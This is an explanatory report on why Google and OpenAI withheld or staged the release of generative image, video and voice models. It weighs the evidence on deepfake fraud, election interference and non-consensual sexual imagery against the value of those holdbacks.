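# Generative voice, video and image models withheld or delayed over misuse fears

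## What these models do and how a developer can hold one back

A generative media model is a program that produces speech, images or video, usually from a text request. Since about 2022, these models have been good enough for narration, translation, illustration and some film work. They are also good enough to make deepfakes, which are synthetic audio, images or video that pass for real recordings of a person or event. Partly for that reason, several developers have kept finished models from the public. Google withheld Imagen, an image generator, and Imagen Video. OpenAI withheld a speech model (Voice Engine), a spoken-conversation feature (Advanced Voice Mode) and a video generator (Sora).

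A holdback is a developer's decision not to release a working model, to release only part of it, or to delay its release.

### Cloning a voice from a short sample

Voice cloning generates new speech in a particular person's voice from a short sample. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) briefly describes the method. Engineers train the model on recordings paired with transcripts until it can predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text. The recordings cover different voices, accents and speaking styles, so the model also learns how speakers differ.

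To clone someone's voice, a user supplies 15 seconds of that person's speech and a new line of text. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, bringing the sound closer to how that speaker would read the line. The speech sample is an input, like the text, so nobody retrains or adjusts the model for the new speaker.

A text-to-speech service with preset voices can run on the same model as a voice-cloning tool. The difference, which matters for release, is whether the developer or the user chooses the voice sample. Developers usually record preset voices with paid actors. In November 2023 OpenAI opened a text-to-speech service with six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor.

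### Making a picture out of noise

The step-by-step removal of noise is called diffusion, and Imagen and Sora both depend on it. In training, engineers take a real picture and mix random noise into it:

noisy picture = *a* × picture + *b* × noise

For light noise, *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0; for heavy noise, the reverse is true. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and a caption, and estimates the noise. The engineers know exactly what noise they added, so they can score the estimate, typically by squared error, and adjust the network to reduce the error.

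To generate an image, the program works in reverse, starting from pure noise with no picture underneath. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts a portion of it, and the two steps repeat many times until an image remains. The user's request takes the place of the training caption and steers each estimate towards pictures that match it.

According to its project web page, Google Research's *Imagen* turns a request into an image in three steps. A language model converts the request into numbers, a diffusion model uses them to make an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more diffusion models enlarge that to 256 by 256 and then 1,024 by 1,024.

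Video is harder because things have to stay the same from one frame to the next. OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, a safety document dated 9 December 2024, describes how the system compresses video and divides the result into small blocks that span space and time. The system works on many frames at once, so a person who walks behind a wall can look the same when they come out the other side. Sora can also animate a still image, so someone could use a photograph to imitate a real person, much as they could use the 15-second sample to clone a voice. OpenAI restricted uploads of faces at launch.

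### The scale from closed to open

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), sorted five years of generative systems by how much access their developers gave. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, used six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The media cases cluster towards the closed end, so a finer scale is useful there:

1. Nothing disclosed. Outsiders do not know that the model exists.
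2. A paper without the model. The developer publishes the method and results but keeps the code and the weights, the numbers that training produces and without which the model does not run. Google did this with Imagen.
3. Demonstration only. The public sees outputs, and nobody outside operates the model. When Bloomberg's journalists tried Sora in early 2024 they submitted four requests, OpenAI ran them itself, and two videos came back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack*.
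4. Access for chosen partners, normally under a contract that limits what they may do.
5. A product with features removed, such as speech with preset voices and no cloning.
6. Staged access. The developer releases versions, or admits users, a group at a time.
7. Full release. Anyone may use everything the product does, through a website or a programming interface (API), while the model stays on the developer's servers.
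8. Open weights. Anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer's control.

Solaiman treats the first three as one level, "fully closed", because only the developer can study the model. She warns that developers can pick flattering demonstrations, such as ones showing only animals or human silhouettes, which leave outsiders unable to judge how a system depicts people. At the open end of the scale, she separates downloadable models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the training data and other components.

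A model can be at two points on the scale at once. By early 2024 Voice Engine was both a product with preset voices for ordinary ChatGPT users and a cloning tool for a handful of partners. Staged access, unlike the other options, is a timetable for moving along the scale, and it can start almost anywhere on it. A developer can also lose control of the timetable. In 2022 the British company Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights afterwards, but Solaiman notes that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

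The largest jump on the scale is between full release and open weights. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains it by treating a model as both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Once a developer shares the file, they cannot take it back, and the recipient can pass it on or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A developer who keeps the file and only lets people use the model can vet customers, refuse certain requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane, then at Oxford, calls this structured access. It needs controls on modification and copying as well as on use, since a user could otherwise remove the limits on use.

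Sharing only some of a model's files does not allow good uses while preventing misuse. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code that makes it produce text, because its replies were often offensive. As Shevlane points out, users then either could not use the chatbot or found replacement code online and could use it fully.

One objection to structured access is that it leaves a few firms deciding who may do what. Solaiman takes this seriously, because large companies with narrow interests gain influence and outside researchers lose the access they need for audits. Shevlane answers that open release lets each user use the model but gives them no say over how others use it. He also doubts that the weak gain most from unrestricted tools, and compares them to handcuffs, which mainly help people who already have the power to arrest. He would rather have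 governments or independent bodies set the rules of access. That seems right, but it answers the objection only where such a body exists, and in the cases here the developers made the decisions themselves.

### GPT-2 as the precedent

The argument over holding models back started with text. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model, for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It listed fake news articles, online impersonation and automated spam and phishing among the possible uses. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right.

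OpenAI then released the model in stages over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The full version came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

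Four research organisations studied the models before the public could use them. Under the standard agreement, they could use a model only for approved research, could not pass it on, and had to report their progress every four weeks. They also had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse consent only on safety grounds.

In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI took the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what was already public. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training on extremist writing could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector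 caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% or better.

OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, which had faded by mid-May. But they acknowledged that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminal groups were doing. The lack of strong evidence over nine months also doesn't show that the holdback prevented misuse, since others were building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and a team at Brown University published a similar model that month, in part to prove that it could be done. From the start, some AI researchers thought the holdback a smart precaution and others a publicity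 stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

The surest gain was time for research, and some of that research informed the final decision. Shevlane identifies a weakness in GPT-2's release as a method of control: OpenAI gave out the model files. The smaller models were worse at everything, including good uses, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it. He classes the release as selective disclosure, not structured access. With GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and sold access, partly for commercial reasons. Google and OpenAI have also kept their media models on their own servers.

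### Two reasons to hold back

A misuse holdback is meant to stop people from using the model to harm others. It works only to the extent that would-be misusers have no good substitute tool available.

In a race holdback, a developer withholds or delays a model to avoid speeding up rivals' work on more capable AI. Competitors could learn from a release or feel pressure to respond to it, so a developer might hold back even a model that nobody could misuse.

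In 2019, OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-2 because of misuse, but added that the techniques behind it were so central to the field that nobody could control such research without slowing AI as a whole. In the five media cases, the developers also cited misuse, though seldom as the only reason. Google Research cited biased training data as well. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which discusses Voice Engine, OpenAI put the risks of imitating real voices first, calling them "especially top of mind in an election year". Sora had technical faults in addition to the misuse concerns. Developers may also have commercial motives that they do not mention.

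A model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to either kind of holdback. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* links the closure to a plan to move computing power to coding tools and business customers.

| Model | First shown | Released | Reason stated for the holdback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (Google, images) | May 2022, as a paper with sample images | Later versions reached Google's cloud customers from 2023 | Risk of misuse; stereotypes and offensive material in the training data |
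| Imagen Video (Google, video) | October 2022, as a paper with sample clips | Never under that name; Google presented a later video model, Veo, in 2024 | Violent or explicit content, and social biases that filters could miss |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, cloned voices) | March 2024; preset voices in ChatGPT from September 2023 | No general release; as of late 2026, cloning from a recording is open only to eligible customers | Impersonation, with elections approaching |
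| Advanced Voice Mode (OpenAI, spoken conversation) | May 2024 | July 2024 to a small group of subscribers, September 2024 more widely; preset voices only | More work on detecting and refusing certain content; server capacity |
| Sora (OpenAI, video) | February 2024 | December 2024, for adults; app closed April 2026 | Safety risks in an election year; model not technically ready |

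## What the labs feared from deepfakes and what has been measured since

When OpenAI presented Voice Engine in March 2024, it could draw on three widely reported deepfake cases from the previous six months or so. A faked recording of an opposition leader had circulated just before Slovakia's election in September 2023. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice, and a clerk in Hong Kong sent about HK$200 million to criminals after a faked video call. Google had decided to withhold Imagen in 2022, before these incidents, so it was reasoning mainly from what such a model could do.

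In each kind of harm, making a convincing file is an early step. Someone then has to get it to the target. In fraud and election deception, the target also has to believe it and act on it, by paying money or staying at home on polling day. Withholding a model interferes only with making the file, so its effect depends on whether the harm requires that file, as well as on whether substitutes are available.

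### Impersonation fraud

A fraudster impersonating a particular person needs recordings of that person, a tool that turns them into new speech or video, a way to reach the victim, a plausible story and bank accounts to receive the money. The recordings are often already public, and withholding a model removes one possible tool.

In the Hong Kong case, the fraudster posed as the chief financial officer at the company's head office in Britain, emailed the clerk and invited them to a group video call about confidential transactions. Police initially said that everyone on the call except the clerk was fake, the city's public broadcaster RTHK (2024) reported. The clerk made 15 transfers to five local accounts. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim, according to MyJoyOnline.

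The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, reports that police believed the fraudster had made the video in advance from public clips and recordings of the officer. Because the video was prerecorded, the clerk never had a real exchange with anyone on the call. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* adds that the criminals also used WhatsApp and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible.

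The fake video therefore served only to make an email and some text messages believable. That was probably decisive, but it did not require a model that could hold a conversation. The fraud also took place before OpenAI had shown Sora, and when only a few chosen partners could clone voices with Voice Engine, so the criminals had almost certainly found other tools. Hong Kong's police recommended telephoning the person to check before sending money, which works however good the fake is.

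Police there have counted deepfake fraud separately since 2023, and by 31 May 2024 they had recorded three cases. In the earliest, a gang used stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people. In the latest, a "fake boss" on a video call of nearly 30 minutes persuaded a trading company employee to send almost HK$4 million. The other case, the Arup call, accounts for about 98% of the money in the three. Police also knew of 21 online clips that impersonated officials or celebrities, but had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

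Tan Yueheng, the legislator who asked for the figures, had cited an unnamed study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in a year. A tenfold rise is easy to reach from a small base. Many figures of this kind come from firms that sell deepfake detection or identity checks, which typically count attempts against their own customers and benefit from alarm. Police counts are too low, since victims may never learn that the voice was synthetic and many do not report the crime at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also finds that criminal misuse of AI-generated content is well documented but that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. Nobody yet knows what share of impersonation fraud depends on cloned voices.

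### Whether listeners can tell

Researchers have better evidence on whether a listener would believe a cloned voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using a commercial service from ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden call. In one experiment, 304 people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being warned that some voices might be synthetic. In a second, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated.

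Listeners in the second experiment correctly identified clones 60.8% of the time and real voices 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. The average clip lasted about five seconds, while the Biden call lasted 40, so a real call may give listeners more evidence to judge by. But these listeners knew that some of the voices were fake, and people answering the phone usually don't.

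Tang and Groh (2026) repeated the same-person question on a larger scale in *VIPBench*, with 1,290 listeners, 100 public figures and clones from a different company's software. At first sight, their listeners were much harder to convince.

| What the listener heard | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (share of responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
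| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

Most of the difference is in the top row. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice can vary a lot from one occasion to the next, and their listeners failed to match two genuine recordings of the same person almost a third of the time. Clones did about 83% as well as genuine recordings in one study and about 86% as well in the other. This comparison is rough, because one figure is a median and the other an average, but it puts the two results closer together than the headline numbers do.

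Neither experiment reproduces a scam. In nearly four out of five of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener did not pick the speaker's correct name. A fraudster who calls a parent in a child's voice is imitating someone the parent knows well, and people who know a speaker are generally better at matching the voice. But the fraudster can also use a bad phone line, claim there is a crisis and press the parent to hurry.

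*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real call by using short scripts for bank, tax, lottery and prize scams. People and synthetic voices read the same scripts, and 22 participants labeled 16 clips as human or AI. They were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, and often mistook each kind for the other. The exact figure deserves little weight because the test used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, and the synthetic voices weren't clones of anyone.

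Training people to tell deepfake voices from real ones has not worked well so far. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an earlier online experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners were about 73% accurate, and hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

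Voice clones can also target software, such as the systems banks use to recognise customers by voice. Tang and Groh expect that a system trained only to match speakers would often accept clones, including some that a human listener would think were a different person.

On this evidence, OpenAI was right that a cloning tool would produce voices good enough to deceive. People cannot reliably recognize a cloned voice by ear, so stopping the fraud depends on limiting access to the tool, checking payments, and calling back on a known number.

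### The New Hampshire calls and the Slovak recording

A deepfake can affect an election only if its maker gets it in front of voters, those voters believe it, and enough of them change their vote or stay home because of it. Withholding a model only stops people from making the deepfake.

The New Hampshire case is unusually well documented because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, obtained the participants' emails and payment records. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script the weekend before the state's Democratic primary on 23 January 2024. It told voters to "save" their vote for November and included "malarkey", a word Biden is known for. Kramer sent it to Paul Carpenter, a magician he knew, who made the recording with ElevenLabs' software and received $150. Carpenter said the audio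 took him 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Pindrop, a firm that sells voice-fraud detection, also traced the recording to ElevenLabs, which matches Carpenter's account.

Kramer had already approached a calling company, and he now sent it the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters. He chose a local number to appear on their phones because people are more likely to answer a local call. The number belonged to the household of a former state party chair who was running a campaign for Biden. The company placed 9,581 calls on the evening of Sunday 21 January.

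The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID. It charged $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because of the gravity of the offence. The law required the FCC to show that Kramer intended to defraud or cause harm, not that he succeeded, so the fine is not evidence that the calls kept anyone from voting. Lingo Telecom, which carried some of the calls, settled for $1 million. On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the FCC had already confirmed that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices cover AI-generated ones.

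Kramer admitted organising the calls and told investigators he would not apologise for them. He claimed he had wanted to bring about new rules on AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 11 counts of voter suppression and all 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to Werner (2025) in *Political Operative Acquitted in AI Biden Robocall Case*. In a separate civil suit, the three companies settled and a court order against Kramer ended the case, as the League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, reported.

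Withholding Voice Engine could not have stopped the calls. Barrington and colleagues note that ElevenLabs was already selling instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. Kramer also relied on a voter list, a calling company and a borrowed phone number, none of which came from an AI developer.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake audio clip appeared on Telegram. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both denied it at once, and AFP fact-checkers flagged it as a fake. But the denials were hard to spread because the media and politicians in Slovakia are not supposed to discuss the campaign in the 48 hours before polling. The security researcher Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* that Meta's rules against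 manipulated media covered only video at the time. The clip reached more than 100,000 people, according to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*. Police closed their investigation because they could not trace the clip's maker, and a prosecutor ordered them to reopen it.

Šimečka had led in the polls but lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Some newspapers asked whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, doubt that it was. They suspect the polls understated Fico's support because his voters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to answer them. Many Slovaks already sympathised with Russia, and pro-Kremlin websites had been trying to influence Slovak opinion since at least 2010. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than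 half believed false stories about election manipulation.

The widespread distrust shown by that last figure makes Fico's win less surprising without the clip, but it also made people readier to believe a recording about a rigged vote. De Nadal and Jančárik do not claim that the clip had no effect. They warn that researchers cannot see much of what circulates on Telegram, and they note that prominent politicians shared the recording. Nobody has measured how many votes the clip changed, and after this long probably nobody could.

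### Counting deepfakes in the elections of 2024 and 2025

Public worry was high before the 2024 elections and stayed high. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's review of the evidence, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to make fake content, and another survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information.

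Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested these worries against the magazine WIRED's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they examined every case in the database, asking whether each case was meant to deceive and what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

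Half of the 78 were not deceptive. For example, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. The other 39 were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in each case a voice actor, video editor or Photoshop expert could have done much the same for a few hundred dollars at most. The Biden call was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator would have worked about as well. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, an American education group, which found that "cheap fakes", meaning ordinary edits, staged scenes or clips out of context, were seven times as common as AI-generated material in misinformation about the 2024 American election.

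They argue more broadly that demand limits the spread of false political stories, which mostly reach people who already want to believe them. These people don't need a polished fake, and they already have more false stories than they can take in. If that is right, withholding a model to protect an election would make little difference, because more or better fakes would only add to the excess.

The database holds only cases that journalists noticed, so it cannot measure the whole problem. A fake shared among family members on WhatsApp is less likely to be included than one posted by a presidential candidate. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, but note that a separate German Marshall Fund list covering a somewhat longer period has only 133. They also excluded four cases in which criminals used fake politicians to sell financial scams, because scams work differently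 and better video might make them more convincing. That makes sense for a study of political misinformation, but a developer deciding whether to release a video model has no reason to leave scams out.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reached a similar result by following elections as they happened. In May 2024 its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that the centre confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election that July, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections. The researchers found no meaningful effect on the results. In the American campaign they found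 the volume of such material "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate", as quoted in the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, but still no measurable effect on the outcome.

The Alan Turing Institute gave Parliament two explanations. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with false statements from politicians and social media influencers, and the people who consumed it mostly already agreed with it, so it hardened partisan views and did not win over undecided voters.

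*Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests another reason why deceptive fakes were rarer than expected. It reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their AI use obvious, or to use AI to flatter their own side, because hidden attacks could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. Those risks matter less to an anonymous account or a foreign government, and the Slovak police never found their suspect.

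By late 2025 the Turing centre (CETaS) was describing a more varied problem. In an analysis of that year's elections, it pointed to financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk, and said some political parties were making matters worse. The analysis describes new tactics but does not show that a deepfake changed a result in 2025.

### What the election counts leave out

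The case that the fears were overstated is strong on election results but weaker on harm in general, for reasons that some of the sceptics accept.

A deepfake could shift a few thousand votes without anyone being able to detect the effect, because turnout and vote shares change for many reasons at once and no researcher has a comparison group that did not hear the Slovak clip. A finding of "no measurable effect" is good evidence that AI did not cause a landslide, but it provides little evidence about whether a deepfake decided a very close race.

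Fakes may also damage trust without changing anyone's vote. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, found no quantifiable effect on election outcomes but argued that deepfakes can erode trust and deepen divisions in ways that are difficult to measure. For example, once people know that recordings can be faked, a politician can dismiss a genuine one. Kapoor and Narayanan list this "liar's dividend" among the real dangers of synthetic media. The evidence for lost trust is weaker than the evidence on election results, and some of the damage may come from the warnings themselves. The Turing researchers feared that both AI threats and the hype around them were eroding trust, according to DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site. Developers add a little to that hype when they cite elections as grounds for withholding a model.

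The third gap concerns harm to the people depicted, which can occur whether or not a deepfake changes an election result. Before Bangladesh's 2024 election, deepfakes of women in opposition politics circulated, showing one in a bikini and another in a swimming pool, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence and elections*.

### Non-consensual sexual images

Sexual deepfakes take fewer steps than fraud or election deception. Someone puts ordinary photographs of a person, often from social media, into an image generator or a "nudify" app to produce a naked or sexual picture. They then send it to the person's classmates or colleagues, post it, or threaten to post it unless the person pays.

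A fake intimate image humiliates the victim even if every viewer knows it is fake, and a threat to publish it can work before anyone else has seen it. Warning labels, fact-checks and better-trained viewers therefore help much less than they do against a fake speech. Once the image exists, the remaining ways to prevent harm are to stop its spread or deter the person who has it. Hong Kong, for example, made it an offence in 2021 to publish intimate images without consent, or to threaten to, including images altered with AI.

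Preventing the file from being made matters most for this harm. But even a quite crude substitute can work, since the picture does not have to fool anyone.

Counts of pornographic deepfakes are poor but larger than those of election deepfakes. Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold deepfake detection, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. People still quote that percentage widely, but Deeptrace had a commercial interest in the problem, its count covers only videos it could find on public websites, and the figure predates every model in this report's main cases.

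*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues, 2024) is more useful because it surveyed people directly. Of more than 16,000 respondents in ten countries, 2.2% reported that someone had made or shared synthetic intimate images of them, or had threatened to. That is about 350 people, compared with 78 election cases worldwide in a year in WIRED's database. The two counts differ in kind, since the survey covers lifetime experience and the database covers incidents that reached the press. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question, and others will not know that an image of them exists. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the public paid more attention to the smaller problem.

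Figures on child sexual exploitation involving generative AI come mainly from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports from technology companies in the United States. It received about 4,700 such reports in 2023 and about 67,000 in 2024. The caseload grew rapidly, but part of the increase may be due to companies looking harder. The figures also count reports rather than victims, so they do not measure the rate of abuse.

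The evidence on sexual images points to a different kind of restriction by developers from the evidence on elections. A clone of Biden's voice was one of several ways to make the New Hampshire call, and any effect on the vote would have ended when the polls closed two days later. A tool that undresses people in photographs causes harm with each use, at any time of year. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's Grok chatbot made sexualised images of real women in large numbers. Delaying such a tool until after an election would not protect the people in the pictures. Refusing uploads of real people's photographs, or refusing to produce sexual images of them, would help, at least against misusers who do not move to another tool.

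## Google published its image and video research and kept the models

Between May 2022 and January 2024, Google researchers published papers on five models that generate images or video from text: Imagen, Parti, Imagen Video, Phenaki and Lumiere. The papers described each method and showed samples, but Google kept the weights and the working code, so outsiders could not try their own prompts. Google now sells successors to these models to the public.

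### What the papers gave away

Google announced Imagen on 23 May 2022, and 9to5Google (2022) mentioned an interactive demo on the project's website. Visitors clicked on words in a menu to build a request, such as an oil painting of a raccoon wearing sunglasses and a red shirt, playing a guitar on a beach. Google Research's menu allows 360 different requests, all for a panda, a cat, a dog or a raccoon. Solaiman's warning about flattering demonstrations that show only animals applies here.

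Google withheld much less from its research paper. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of each of Imagen's three diffusion models, the length of the training and the number of chips used. It also includes sample code for a technique that makes pictures follow the request closely without garish colours. A well-funded laboratory could have built something similar from this information.

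Google also published DrawBench, a set of 200 test prompts in 11 categories, including counting, spatial relations and misspelled words. Other developers could try the prompts on their own models but not on Imagen, so they had to trust Google's scores for it. In another Google test, raters saw a real photograph and an Imagen picture and chose the more realistic one. They chose Imagen's about 39% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. The figure rose to about 44% when the researchers left out captions that mentioned people, so Imagen was less convincing at depicting people, the subject that matters most for deepfakes.

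Parti followed in June 2022. It works more like a language model than like Imagen. It builds a picture by predicting a sequence of 1,024 small pieces, one after another, each from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) released more than 1,600 test prompts and were unusually open about the model's failures. It could not reliably count beyond seven objects, and when asked for a plate with no bananas, it tended to draw bananas. They acknowledged picking the best pictures after many attempts, and illustrated this with a prompt about a sloth and a van that went wrong as they added details. They also used animals in place of human characters because of concerns about misuse and bias, and found that bears and raccoons worked better than geckos.

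Google presented two video systems in October 2022. Imagen Video made sharp clips of about five seconds. Phenaki made rougher videos of up to a couple of minutes from a series of requests, and could also animate a photograph. Outsiders did not know at first who had built Phenaki, because its paper was under anonymous review. According to The Decoder's *Imagen Video*, Jonathan Ho, the lead author of the Imagen Video paper, revealed on Twitter that Phenaki was also a Google project. By November Google was showing clips that combined Phenaki's length with Imagen Video's sharpness.

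Google published *Lumiere* in January 2024, when several companies were already selling video generators. Earlier systems typically generated widely spaced frames and then filled in the gaps, which made long movements inconsistent. Lumiere generates all the frames of a five-second clip together. It can also animate a still image or replace an object in an existing video. *Lumiere* (2024) reports a test, run by Google, in which raters preferred Lumiere's clips to those of two commercial products, Gen-2 and Pika, on both quality and match to the request. Google collected about 400 judgments for each comparison and question. If the result is right, Google was withholding a better video generator than the public could buy.

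| Model | Published | Training material | What Google shared | Reasons stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | May 2022 | About 460 million captioned images from internal collections, plus LAION-400M | Paper, samples, DrawBench, menu of animal pictures | Misuse; biased and explicit training data; poor pictures of people |
| Parti | June 2022 | A heavily filtered collection, then LAION-400M in a later stage | Paper, samples, PartiPrompts test requests | Deepfakes; biased and explicit training data |
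| Imagen Video | October 2022 | 14 million captioned videos, 60 million captioned images, LAION-400M | Paper, sample clips | Fake or explicit content; social bias that filters missed |
| Phenaki | October 2022 | About 15 million captioned videos, 50 million captioned images, LAION-400M | Paper, sample clips | Fake videos of real people; biased and explicit training data |
| Lumiere | January 2024 | 30 million captioned videos, on top of an existing image generator | Paper, sample clips | No release decision stated; a short warning about fake or harmful content |

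### Misuse by users and faults learned from data

Google's researchers gave two main reasons for withholding the 2022 models. People might use them to harm others, and the models could reproduce prejudice and explicit material from their training data even for users who meant no harm.

Saharia and colleagues named harassment and misinformation as possible misuses, and said that such concerns informed their decision not to release code or a public demo. Yu and colleagues worried about deepfakes. They suggested putting an invisible watermark on every picture so that anyone could check whether Parti had made it, but noted that this would not help a person whose likeness someone had used without consent. *Phenaki* (2022) raised the same problem for video. Google's researchers thought its clips were not yet indistinguishable from real ones, but that a chosen set of samples could be "even today".

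The concern about training data centred on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) found that it contained depictions of rape, pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google trained all four of its 2022 models on data that included LAION-400M. Saharia and colleagues had filtered pornography and toxic language out of part of their data, but they took this audit as evidence that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time".

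The researchers had chosen to use this material. Yu and colleagues added LAION-400M late in Parti's training because it improved the results, then found that the model produced explicit images in some contexts. Phenaki's developers also got better results with it. Image collections teach a video model things that its videos don't contain, such as what a pencil drawing looks like. Using LAION-400M was defensible in a research prototype that nobody outside Google would use, but in doing so the researchers partly created one of their own reasons for not releasing the models.

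Imagen and Imagen Video had another source of bias in T5-XXL, the language model they used to interpret users' requests. Saharia and colleagues described the web text used to train such models as "uncurated". They did not alter T5-XXL, and they acknowledged that Imagen inherited its social biases. In small internal checks, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Yu and colleagues noticed that requests mentioning wedding clothes seemed to produce stereotypically female and Western outfits.

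Misuse and learned bias need different remedies. If 95 of every 100 pictures of "a lawyer" show a man, the bias is visible only across a large batch. A filter that checks one request or picture at a time would find nothing to reject, because each is unobjectionable on its own.

Google tested two filters for its Imagen Video model, one on users' requests and one on the finished videos. According to Google Research's paper *Imagen Video*, internal tests suggested that the filters could remove much of the explicit and violent content, but that social biases and stereotypes were hard to detect and filter. The company gave no detection rates for these tests, so it is unclear how much the filters missed. Google decided not to release the model or its source code until it had dealt with these concerns.

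A filter can catch a fault that is visible in a single output, such as an explicit image, even if the model learned it from bad data. Developers can also block requests, vet users and add watermarks to limit such faults and deliberate misuse. To reduce stereotypes, they have to change the training data or adjust the model, then measure thousands of outputs to see whether the change worked. Phenaki's developers were already training a version on cleaner data, and Yu and colleagues planned to measure Parti's biases and recalibrate it.

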